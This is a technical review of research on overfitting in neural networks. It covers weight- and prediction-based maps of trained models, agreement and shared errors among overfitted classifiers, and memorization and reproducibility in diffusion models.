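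A model trained only on synthetic images may do badly on photographs because they are unlike its training data. It could still have no generalization gap, meaning that it does equally well on its training images and on new synthetic images of the same kind. Huh and colleagues had no reason to measure this gap because they were interested in how widely useful each representation was.

One would also expect the weak models to be scattered because nearly every one was trained on a different image set, though most were ResNet-18 networks trained by the same method. In Abel and colleagues' collection, each set of networks was trained on the same data with different settings. Neither collection contains a group of networks known to have overfitted either the same data or different samples from the same source.

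The map also exaggerates differences between weak models, because it uses the negative logarithm of neighbour overlap as its distance. On this scale, overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01 differ as much as overlaps of 0.8 and 0.4, although 0.01 is no more than chance would give. The average overlap among models that solved similar numbers of tasks is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the map. But it compares weak models only with other weak models, and finding a shared offset would also require the overlap between weak and strong models.

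The trend also depends on the measure. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models that handle the same kind of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes performance as linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance removed much of the trend under CKA, but they studied pairs of vision and language models, not these 78.

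### Maps based on weights

One can also map networks by their weights, without running them on any images. The main obstacle is that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes a network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. The MNIST perceptrons of Abel and colleagues, with hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, each have 50! × 20!, or about 7 × 10⁸², equivalent positions.

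Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the Classifier*, trained 16,000 small convolutional networks on five image collections. They chose the optimizer, the activation function, the distribution of the starting weights and other settings at random. They then trained classifiers to recognize these settings from the finished weights. The classifiers did fairly well on every setting except the batch size, the number of images per update. A classifier given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, could still recognize many settings. The distribution of the starting weights was the easiest to recognize.

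These networks are poorly suited to studying overfitting. All of them used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and early stopping, two common protections against overfitting. Many of the networks that performed poorly had not learned. Test accuracies in the main group of 13,000 networks formed two separate peaks, and excluding the networks in the lower peak left about 10,500.

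In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) mapped all 13,000 networks. They cut each network's list of weights into 32 consecutive stretches and counted how many weights in each stretch fell into each of 32 size ranges. This gave 1,024 numbers per network, which hardly depend on the order of the units. They used UMAP to position the networks by these numbers and coloured them by test accuracy, rescaled so that the worst network on each image collection scored 0% and the best 100%.

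Many of the weak networks were close together on this map. One cluster contained 1,079 networks with an average rescaled accuracy of 10.8%, and another contained 137 with an average of 2.4%. The networks in both clusters had started with constant weights, which probably explains the poor results, because units that start out identical receive much the same updates and have difficulty specializing. These networks share a cause of failure, whereas the weak networks studied by Huh and colleagues had different training data and were spread out.

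However, a network's position on the map did not reliably indicate its accuracy. In a cluster of 258 mostly successful networks, Eilertsen and colleagues point out two that were trained on MNIST and had similar weight distributions. One classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly and the other 19.6%. This kind of description can therefore fail to distinguish a good network from a very bad one, so it could miss overfitting as well.

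### Predicting accuracy and the generalization gap

Researchers can also train a second model to predict a network's performance from a description of the network. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 convolutional networks, each with 4,970 weights, on four image collections. They summarized each network by 56 numbers, such as the mean, variance and quartiles of the weights in each layer. A model made of many decision trees predicted test accuracy from these numbers with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

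We can learn little about overfitting from this result, because Unterthiner and colleagues observed none in the collection. Training and test accuracy hardly differed, even for networks trained on a tenth of the data, probably because the networks were so small. The predictions therefore concerned how well each network had learned its task. Much of this could be predicted from the training settings alone, which gave an R² of 0.92 to 0.94.

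Unterthiner and colleagues then applied a predictor trained on the small CIFAR-10 networks to 216 larger ResNets that could overfit. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Rankings compared | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
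| Training and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The predictor ranked the networks better than chance, but its predictions followed training accuracy more closely than test accuracy. The difference was largest for the wide ResNets, whose training and test accuracy agreed least. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that the predictor uses signs of high training accuracy as a shortcut. If so, it would give similar predictions for an overfitted network and one that generalizes well, since both fit their training data.

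The 216 ResNets came from a 2019 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, which predicted the generalization gap itself. As Unterthiner and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how far each training image lies from the nearest boundary between classes in each hidden layer. A linear formula then predicts the gap from the distribution of these distances.

Unterthiner and colleagues noticed a possible flaw in that study. Jiang and colleagues had trained three networks with each combination of settings, and networks with the same settings could end up in both the group used to fit the formula and the group used to test it. The gap varied far less between such copies than between networks in general, with a variance of about 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻³ (standard deviations of roughly 0.3 and 3 percentage points). A formula that only reflected the settings could therefore have predicted the gap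 well.

In this collection, the training recipe almost entirely determined how much a network overfitted, and the random start hardly mattered. But networks that overfit by the same amount are not necessarily similar, since they may make errors on different images.

In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) trained a neural network to compress the weights of other networks into short lists of numbers from which it could reconstruct them. One version was also trained to produce similar lists for altered copies of the same network, such as copies with the units in a different order. Linear formulas applied to these lists predicted test accuracy and the generalization gap better than earlier methods did.

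Several of the collections that Schürholt and colleagues used came from Unterthiner and colleagues, whose networks had hardly any gap between training and test accuracy. A high R² for predicting the gap would mean little there, because a formula can explain most of the variation even when the variation is tiny. Schürholt and colleagues include UMAP maps of networks, but colour them by how the starting weights were chosen rather than by the gap.

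### A shared signature is not a cluster

Suppose that a formula could read the gap of strongly overfitted networks from a description of their weights or activations. The overfitted networks would then have a signature in common, but they could still lie far apart. Let the vector x describe a network, and let the formula be linear:

predicted gap = w·x + b

All networks with a predicted gap of 40 points lie on a flat surface perpendicular to w. The formula doesn't restrict where on that surface they lie.

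For example, each network might be described by 56 numbers. The first is 0 for good networks and 4 for overfitted ones, so it is enough to identify every overfitted network without error. The other 55 vary independently from network to network, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Two overfitted networks are then typically √(55 × 2 × 2²), or about 21.0, units apart, and an overfitted and a good network are about 21.4 units apart. Because these distances are so similar, a clustering method would not find the two groups, and they would overlap on most maps.

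An accurate linear formula guarantees a shared offset. If the average gap of the overfitted group exceeds that of the good group by Δ, the offset s must satisfy w·s = Δ, so its length S is at least Δ/|w|. In the example, S is 4, but the offset accounts for only 7% of the overfitted networks' squared distance from the centre of the good ones, and scatter accounts for the rest.

If a nonlinear formula can identify overfitted networks, that doesn't guarantee that their average position differs from that of good networks. For example, if the overfitted networks surround the good ones at a fixed distance in all directions, that distance identifies them perfectly, but both groups have the same average position. This possibility is relevant to the weight statistics because, on CIFAR-10, the decision trees of Unterthiner and colleagues reached an R² of 0.984, while an essentially linear formula applied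 to the same 56 numbers reached only 0.727.

In 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues also noted that a classifier can learn to tell apart networks trained with different settings, even though these may well be closer to one another in weight space than networks trained with the same settings. Networks that are grouped together can also perform very differently. In their later map, two networks in the same cluster can differ in accuracy by almost 80 points.

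### The missing map

A brief search found no map that colours networks by their generalization gap, though one may exist. The closest it found is in *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks*, by Agudelo, Guigue and colleagues (2026). They trained perceptrons with three layers of 512 units and repeatedly recorded the labels each network predicted for its training examples. They merged sets of predictions that differed on no more than a chosen share of the examples into a single point on the map, and drew arrows between points to trace each run.

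For each of seven data sets, Agudelo and colleagues trained 20 perceptrons on the true labels and 20 on a single random shuffle of them. With true labels, the networks' paths soon merged and led to one end point or a few closely connected ones. With shuffled labels, the paths stayed apart and often ended at isolated points, so the map looked like a star. When they replaced a growing share of the MNIST labels with random ones, the map changed gradually from the first pattern to the second.

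The isolated end points are puzzling because Agudelo and colleagues report that the networks fitted their training data with either kind of label. If two networks each reproduce 99% of the same labels, they can disagree on at most 2% of the examples. The end points can therefore be separate only if a very small share of differences was enough to put two networks at different points, or if some networks had not fitted the labels that closely. The separate paths are more informative, and they agree with the temporary divergence that Attri and Guth observed during memorization.

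The runs on CIFAR-10 with true labels are the part of the study most relevant to ordinary overfitting. Perceptrons with the same design and settings got only 49% of the test images right, so these networks were overfitted, with a gap of around 50 points between training and test accuracy. Their paths nevertheless merged, which means they made similar sets of predictions on the way to fitting the training images. It isn't clear whether networks that generalize well on CIFAR-10 would follow the same path, because Agudelo and colleagues didn't train any. A map based on the test images would give more direct evidence about shared mistakes, because the networks can still disagree on those images at the end of training.

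A map of the generalization gap could be made with no more networks than earlier studies have used. One could divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into five separate samples of 10,000, then take smaller sets of 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 images from each, giving 20 training sets in all. Training one architecture on each set from five random starts, with and without data augmentation, would produce 200 networks with a wide range of gaps. Another 20 networks, trained on all 50,000 images with augmentation, would serve as examples of good generalization. Discarding every network with more than 1% training error would remove the undertrained and failed ones.

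One would use half of the test images to calculate the gaps and the other half to compare the networks, both by their predictions and by chance-corrected CKA on a fixed hidden layer. One would then colour the same map by gap, training sample, sample size and use of augmentation, and use the original distances to calculate the shared offset and the scatter.

If networks overfitted to the same sample clustered together, apart from those overfitted to other samples, the likely cause would be accidental patterns in each sample. If the offset were instead the same for all five samples, that would suggest an effect of having too little data, like the tendency of minimum-norm models to predict values too close to zero. If networks trained with augmentation separated from the others even when their gaps were equal, the map would mainly reflect the training recipe.

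## Whether overfitted classifiers make the same mistakes

One large map of network predictions contains a group of clearly overfitted networks, although its colours show architecture rather than the generalization gap. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) compares the predictions of 2,296 networks across six architectures. All the networks trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but with different optimizers, batch sizes, weight decay, data augmentation and random starts. Mao and colleagues saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots.

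| Architecture | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| Vision transformer | 0.3% | 32.7% |
| Small ResNet | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Large ResNet | 0.0% | 9.6% |

The fully connected networks, which have four hidden layers, typically fit nearly all their training images but get about 40% of the test images wrong. Half have a test error between 38.1% and 41.9%. The vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, overfit almost as badly. The large ResNets generalize well.

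### The Bhattacharyya distance

Mao and colleagues compared networks u and v by the class probabilities p that each gives to the same N images:

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pᵤ(c|n) · pᵥ(c|n))

This is the Bhattacharyya distance per image. If both networks give an image the same probabilities, the inner sum is 1 and the image adds nothing to the average. If one network gives "ship" 99% and "bird" 1%, and the other gives the reverse, the image adds 1.61. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability lies 1.15 from the correct labels.

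The distance between two networks' predictions depends on their confidence as well as on the labels they choose. According to *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), label disagreement and differences in probability can behave very differently when networks are unsure, as in the case of a ResNet-50 trained on a tenth of ImageNet.

Mao and colleagues drew the map using a method related to classical MDS that treats the Bhattacharyya distance as a squared distance. Because this distance isn't Euclidean, separation along some axes reduces the distance between two points instead of increasing it. Two snapshots can therefore look far apart on the map and still make nearly the same predictions.

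The first three axes explained 76% of the "stress" on training images and 63% on test images, although the prediction space for the test images has 90,000 dimensions. These percentages overstate how alike the networks are, because explained stress depends on the squared strength of each axis and so gives little weight to scatter spread thinly over many axes. In the earlier example of 50 good networks and 50 overfitted ones, where the overfitted networks lie 0.6 from each other and from the good ones, three axes would explain 73% of the stress but contain only 36% of the total squared distance. Mao and colleagues also calculated how well the map reproduces the pairwise distances themselves. On test images, ten axes reproduced about 56%.

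Networks can also follow low-dimensional paths without making the same mistakes. Mao and colleagues found such paths on both training and test images in networks trained on random labels, and Attri and Guth found that such networks disagree widely on new images. Much of the paths' structure probably comes from training itself, because nearly every network starts close to equal probabilities for all classes and moves towards the same labels. Mao and colleagues also suggest that networks all fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues later worked out the low-dimensional paths mathematically for linear networks in *Analytical characterization of sloppiness in neural networks*.

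### Where the overfitted networks end up

The networks' final predictions on the test images are better evidence about shared mistakes. Architecture influenced a network's path more than batch size or optimizer did, and networks that differed only in their random start stayed close together. Mao and colleagues conclude that the fully connected networks all "make the same kind of mistakes". These networks had fitted their training images but misclassified 40% of the test images, so this is direct evidence that overfitted networks of one architecture share a region of prediction space.

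The overfitted networks in that region form several branches, divided by architecture and augmentation. Augmentation changed the path that fully connected networks and vision transformers followed on the test images, but made little difference to convolutional networks. In the study's appendix, fully connected networks with the same test error, between 30% and 40%, can lie far apart.

The fully connected networks and the transformers both ended far from the convolutional networks, but both differ from the convolutional networks in design as well as in how much they overfit. Because every network learned from the same images, the map can't separate the influence of the training data from that of the architecture. Mao and colleagues also don't report how often two fully connected networks give an image the same label, so "the same kind of mistakes" isn't quantified.

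Some snapshots lay well off the main path, more than 2 units from the correct labels. A network that gave every class equal probability would be 1.15 away, so these networks were giving high probability to wrong classes. Mao and colleagues traced about 35% of these snapshots to early training by gradient descent with large batches, and about 55% to later training with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. More than half of the networks that produced them later fit their training set perfectly. These outliers come mostly from unstable or unfinished training and have little to do with overfitting.

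In another experiment, Mao and colleagues first fitted AllCNN networks to three different sets of random labels, then continued training them on the true labels. The networks joined the usual path at various points, without first returning to near equal probabilities. Most were within 0.15 of normally trained networks by about 27% of the way from equal probabilities to the correct labels, which they typically reached within three passes through the data.

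On test images, however, the networks came close to the normally trained ones in mid-training, then moved away and finished with a higher test error. Memorizing random labels had a lasting effect that was hard to see on the training images. The study does not report whether networks that had memorized different random labels moved away in the same direction.

### How often two networks agree

The map doesn't measure how often two networks agree, but counting matching labels does. Suppose two ten-class networks each get 40% of the test images wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the images. They give the same wrong label on another 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or 1.8%, so they agree on about 38%. Without these assumptions, their agreement could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

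Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate samples until each fitted its own sample exactly. The two classifiers usually agreed on test inputs about as often as each was correct, so a pair with 60% accuracy would agree on about 60% of inputs. This held for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 small data sets, including classifiers with high test error.

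Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that networks trained on the same images agree only slightly more than networks trained on different images. The table gives their results for ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. These networks overfitted for the usual reason, too little data. They fitted the training images almost perfectly but got about a third of the test images wrong.

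| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Share of departure in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% | 48% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 48% |
| Random start only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 54% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 55% |

Independent errors would have led to disagreement on about 55% of the images.

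The last column follows from the earlier algebra, with the correct labels in place of the centre g of the good networks. The test error ε corresponds to S² + E², and the disagreement D to 2E², which gives

share in common = 1 − D / (2ε)

When disagreement equals test error, exactly half of the networks' departure from the correct labels is common to all of them, and the other half varies from network to network. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) expresses the same relation in terms of bias and variance. On average, disagreement equals the variance and test error equals half the sum of bias and variance, so disagreement and test error are equal when bias equals variance.

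The share would be 19% even if the networks made errors independently, because the average prediction of networks that are sometimes wrong still differs from the correct label. The remaining 30 percentage points or so arise because the networks tend to misclassify the same images or choose the same wrong labels.

Training the networks on separate images lowered the common share only from about 54% to 48%. This small difference weakens the grey-sky argument, that overfitted networks are alike because they learn the same accidental patterns from a shared training set. Most of what these networks have in common must therefore come from something other than their training sample, such as the architecture, the training method or the difficulty of the test images.

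The training sample may matter more when it is smaller. With 2,000 training images, the networks got 50% to 60% of the test images wrong. Disagreement between networks trained on separate images stayed within about 10% of the test error in relative terms, but for networks trained on the same images it could differ from the error by about 30%. If disagreement were 30% lower than the error, the networks would share a little over 60% of their mistakes.

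Some of the shared mistakes are on difficult images that good networks also miss, but this can't explain all of them. In the third row, both networks must have misclassified at least 18% of the test images, because otherwise they would have disagreed more often. The large ResNets of Mao and colleagues typically missed about 10%. So on at least 8% of the test images, both overfitted networks were wrong and a typical good network was right. Independent errors would also produce some of this overlap, so not all of the 8% is evidence of a common cause.

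### Why agreement tracks accuracy

Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by calibration. Suppose many networks are trained, and 70% of them label each image in some group of test images "ship" while 30% label it "plane". Two networks picked at random disagree, on average, on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of these images. The networks are calibrated as a group if 70% of the images are ships and 30% are planes. A network picked at random is then wrong, on average, on 30% of the ships and 70% of the planes, so its error rate is also 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

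The example also contains both shared and individual mistakes. Most of the networks make the same mistake on the planes, while a minority are wrong on the ships. Which networks are in that minority might change if they were trained again.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement between networks roughly equals their accuracy over the whole test set, but not on each image separately. On some images the networks are wrong more often than they disagree, because they tend to make the same mistake. On others they disagree more often than they are wrong, and these differences roughly cancel out across the test set. The match therefore can't be explained by every network getting the easy images right and guessing on the hard ones, because agreement would then equal accuracy on each image.

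Jiang and colleagues proved that the average difference between disagreement and error can't exceed the calibration error, as they define it. In their experiment, the calibration error was about 0.10 for networks with different random starts and 0.04 for networks that were also trained on different images. They did not explain why groups of networks are calibrated.

Calibration may also fail where overfitting is worst. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, and pointed out that checking it requires labels. Needing labels is a serious drawback when the goal is to estimate accuracy without them, but it matters less here because the test labels are available and one can measure error and disagreement directly.

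Nakkiran and Bansal found that the rule also becomes less accurate on images unlike the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and the rule held for many but not all combinations of training and test style.

The scatter might also have structure, with some runs sharing one weakness and some another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) offers some evidence against this from 1,000 repeats of ImageNet training. Accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would if each image had its own fixed chance of being classified correctly, regardless of how the run did on other images. If runs tended to get large groups of images right or wrong together, accuracy would have varied more. It did vary more on test sets that differed from the training data, which suggests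 real differences between the runs. However, these were standard ImageNet networks, and heavily overfitted ones might behave differently.

### The same confusions on different images

Networks can make the same kind of mistake without making it on the same images. Nakkiran and Bansal sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, with no separate label for cats, and labelled 30% of the training cats as objects. A network that fitted all these labels classified about 30% of the test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals hardly changed.

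More complicated label errors also carried over to the test set. In another experiment, each training example kept its correct label with 50% probability and received one of two wrong labels chosen for its class with probabilities of 20% and 30%. After fitting this noisy training set, the network confused the same classes on the test set at similar rates.

If two such networks each mislabelled a random 30% of the test cats, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the cats. Their confusion matrices would be identical, but only 30% of each network's errors would be on images the other also mislabelled. Preliminary experiments by Nakkiran and Bansal suggest that the mislabelled images do vary in this way when each network learns from a fresh sample with the same kind of noise.

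A biased labelling process could make overfitted networks err in the same direction even if they had no training images in common, because the bias comes from how the labels were produced. Averaging many networks removes much of the effect. If 30% of them classify a given cat as an object, the majority is still right, and Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles did not reproduce the label noise in the way single networks did.

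### Agreement between different architectures

The pairs above had the same architecture. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with a range of architectures, from AlexNet to ResNets and DenseNets. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made errors independently. Two models counted as both wrong even if they gave different wrong labels.

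The models' average test error was 24.4%. For two models with that error, a similarity of 85% means that each misclassifies about 69% of the images the other gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 24%. So different architectures fail on many of the same images, though they may give those images different wrong labels, which this measure does not detect.

The result is weaker evidence about overfitting, because ordinary ImageNet models tend to have modest gaps between training and test error. The ResNet-50 networks that Mao and colleagues trained on ImageNet had a median training error of 15.8% and a test error of 25.2%. Some of the overlap probably comes from ambiguous photographs that are hard for any classifier. Networks can also fail on many of the same images despite clear differences between architectures, such as the large distance between fully connected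 and convolutional networks in the map of CIFAR-10 networks.

### Similar predictions from different internals

Agreement in predictions doesn't guarantee similar hidden layers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that calculate class probabilities from the last hidden layer's activations f(x) and a vector g(y) for each class:

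p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map relates their activations, provided that the activations and class vectors each span all the layer's dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

Suppose the activations in two networks form one cluster per class, arranged around a circle, but the order of the classes differs between the networks. Given an image of a truck, both networks assign most of the probability to "truck", but the second most likely class is "ship" in one and "horse" in the other. Lengthening the class vectors without changing the activations makes both networks more confident, so these second choices receive almost no probability and the predictions become nearly identical. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing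 the length from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the activations stayed at about 0.001.

They saw a similar reordering in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer. Two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was just 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. This pair is weaker evidence than the simulation because the two networks made different predictions, with a divergence of about 1.1.

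A two-unit layer is also unusual. With nine or more units, ten classes can form the simplex of neural collapse, in which every class is equally far from every other, so the classes have no order to rearrange. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar activations.

They also defined a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, which takes unlikely classes into account, and proved that networks separated by a small distance must have similar activations. For overfitted networks, the choice of measure matters most on the training images, where the networks assign nearly the same probabilities even if their hidden layers differ.

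*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses linear networks to show that a network's function and its hidden representation can vary independently. Later weights can undo a rotation of the hidden layer and leave the output unchanged, while changing only the later weights alters the output but not the hidden layer. Being able to predict one network's activations from another's is therefore poor evidence that the two compute the same function.

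*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Despite the apparent contradiction, both this and the linear-network result can be true of overfitted networks, because they compare different things. The paper defines functional similarity by what a newly trained readout could extract from a layer, whereas the linear networks are compared by their actual outputs. In the very wide networks that Umar and colleagues trained on noisy labels, for example, the hidden layers were almost interchangeable although the outputs differed.

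Networks can also match in accuracy while making different mistakes. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, with the images in the same order.

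In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks had a test accuracy of at least 97%, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The average CKA over two hidden layers was only about 0.86. In a longer experiment with five pairs, it was 0.81 after 50,000 shared weight updates, so further training had not removed the difference. The hidden layers nevertheless contained much the same information about the digits. New classifiers trained on them with 500 examples per digit differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

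After 10,000 shared updates, the networks in all 20 pairs had an average test error of about 1.5%, and paired networks disagreed on 2.74% of the images. If both figures refer to the same test images, the two networks in a pair were both wrong on at most about 0.17% of them, or roughly one in eight of each network's mistakes. Disagreement was almost twice the error, so the rule that agreement tracks accuracy failed badly. By the formula above, paired networks shared only about 6% of their departure from the correct labels, compared with about half for the overfitted ResNets.

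These results leave open whether overfitted networks share more of their mistakes than good ones do. Mutlu's pairs had learned the digits in opposite orders, which may have made their mistakes differ, and Jiang and colleagues found that agreement was also close to accuracy in better CIFAR-10 networks. A fair comparison would train good and overfitted networks on the same task in the same way, varying only the amount of training data.

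## Generative models trained on the same data or on different data

Two classifiers that fit the same training labels can still disagree on new images, because those labels don't determine the answers there. Training constrains diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, more tightly. It adds random noise to the training images, with a strength σ that ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image. The network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one with the smallest squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

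The best prediction for a noisy image y is the average of all the clean images it could have come from, weighted by how likely each one is. If the only candidates are the training images xᵢ, this average is

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the weights wᵢ sum to 1. Suppose there are two training images of a single pixel, with values 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel has the value 4. At σ = 10 the best prediction is 4.75, but at σ = 1 it is less than 0.001, practically the first training image. As the noise falls, the nearest training image takes nearly all the weight. A model that minimizes its training loss perfectly therefore turns noise into copies of its training images.

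Some classifiers fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a diffusion model can't do the same.

The formula also determines the best output for every input, because noise can turn a training image into any other image. All models that reach the optimum on the same data therefore compute the same function, whatever their architecture or starting weights. Minimum-norm solutions in linear regression are identical for a similar reason.

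### Separate training sets

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained the two denoisers in each pair on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs. Both denoisers then generated an image from the same starting noise.

With up to 100 images per set, each model produced a near copy of one of its own training images. With 1,000, the output resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the images in either set. At that size, their denoising error was essentially the same on training and test images, so they were not overfitted. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeats the experiment with another type of diffusion model and reports different outputs with 1 or 10 images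 per set and matching outputs by 10,000 to 100,000.

Two models that agree may still share an error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser does. The networks came close to it, but also kept some unnecessary wave-like patterns that follow the contours of the image. The researchers attribute these patterns to a preference built into the architecture and training method. A shared departure from the ideal is therefore not in itself a sign of overfitting.

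### The same training set

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared models trained on the same images. They gave two models the same 10,000 starting noises and counted how often a copy-detection network scored the two images generated from the same noise above 0.6 for similarity, where the maximum is 1. They repeated this with networks and CIFAR-10 subsets of several sizes.

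On small training sets, the models turned the same noise into the same training image. Their outputs also closely matched those of the exact optimum D, which one can calculate without training a network. With more data, agreement fell, then rose again once the models began to generate new images. At that stage, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared seven models with different architectures and training methods, and even the least similar pair agreed on about 70% of the starting noises.

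The table combines the two designs.

| Training images | Two models trained on the same images | Two models trained on separate images |
|---|---|---|
| Few | The same copy | Copies from their own sets |
| Intermediate | Less agreement | Distorted versions of their own images |
| Many | Nearly the same new image | Nearly the same new image |

Diffusion models that have fully memorized their data differ from one another because of the data and hardly at all because of the training run. By contrast, the overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers of Jiang and colleagues agreed only slightly more when trained on the same images than when trained on different ones. A likely reason is that a classifier's loss depends only on its outputs for the training images, while a denoiser's loss also depends on its outputs for every noisy version of them.

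At intermediate dataset sizes, the result also depends on the training run. The networks no longer reach the exact optimum, and they don't yet have enough data to learn the true distribution. Similarly, in the theory of random-features models, the combined effect of the data and the random initialization is largest near the interpolation threshold.

The starting weights can also matter if training changes only part of a network. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took a model already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only its attention layers on a small subset of CIFAR-10. This reduced both copying and reproducibility compared with training from scratch.

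Two older kinds of generative model, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), showed little reproducibility. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that these models don't capture the underlying distribution well. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) offer another explanation in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. A GAN or VAE turns a list of random numbers into an image, and rotating the space of these lists changes which list produces which image without changing the set of images. Two such models could therefore generate the same range of images but give different outputs for the same list, much as two hidden layers can differ by a rotation.

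### A shared error from too little data

Wang and colleagues also investigated why diffusion models trained on separate sets of images agree so closely. Much of the agreement appeared even in a linear denoiser, which learns only the images' mean and covariance (how strongly pixel values vary together). Two random halves of a large collection have nearly the same mean and covariance. When the researchers split a collection so that these differed, the models agreed much less.

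The linear case shows what models trained on separate small samples have in common. Along a direction in which images have variance λ, the ideal linear denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the input's deviation from the mean. With n training images, the average fraction is λ/(λ + κ), where κ is larger than σ² and satisfies

κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

The sum runs over all directions. Suppose there are as many training images as directions, every direction has a variance of 1, and the noise variance σ² is 0.1. Then κ is about 0.37, so the average denoiser keeps 73% of the deviation instead of 91%.

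Denoisers trained on different samples are therefore all biased towards the mean image, for much the same reason that minimum-norm models predict values too close to zero. Wang and colleagues also derived a formula for how much denoisers vary between training samples. In this example, it implies that about 28% of the denoisers' squared error relative to the ideal denoiser is common to all of them, and the rest varies with the training sample.

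To test the theory on deep networks, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 300 to 30,000 images. With up to 1,000 images, the networks largely copied their training sets. With 3,000 or more, each network's outputs were no closer to its own training images than to the other network's. But at 3,000, the generated faces were too smooth and resembled the average face, as the theory predicts. This error shrank with more data and disappeared at about 30,000 images.

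Networks trained on different small samples can thus make the same kind of error, even though the samples have different chance features. The evidence comes from networks that have too little training data but no longer copy their training images. The linear theory doesn't cover memorization, because a linear denoiser can't store individual images. It also greatly underestimates how much deep networks differ from one another.

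### When copying begins

A diffusion model with enough capacity to memorize its training set doesn't do so immediately. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained networks with about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. At first, the loss fell on both training and held-out images. Then the two losses diverged and copies began to appear. By the end of training, copies made up about 1% of the generated images for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones.

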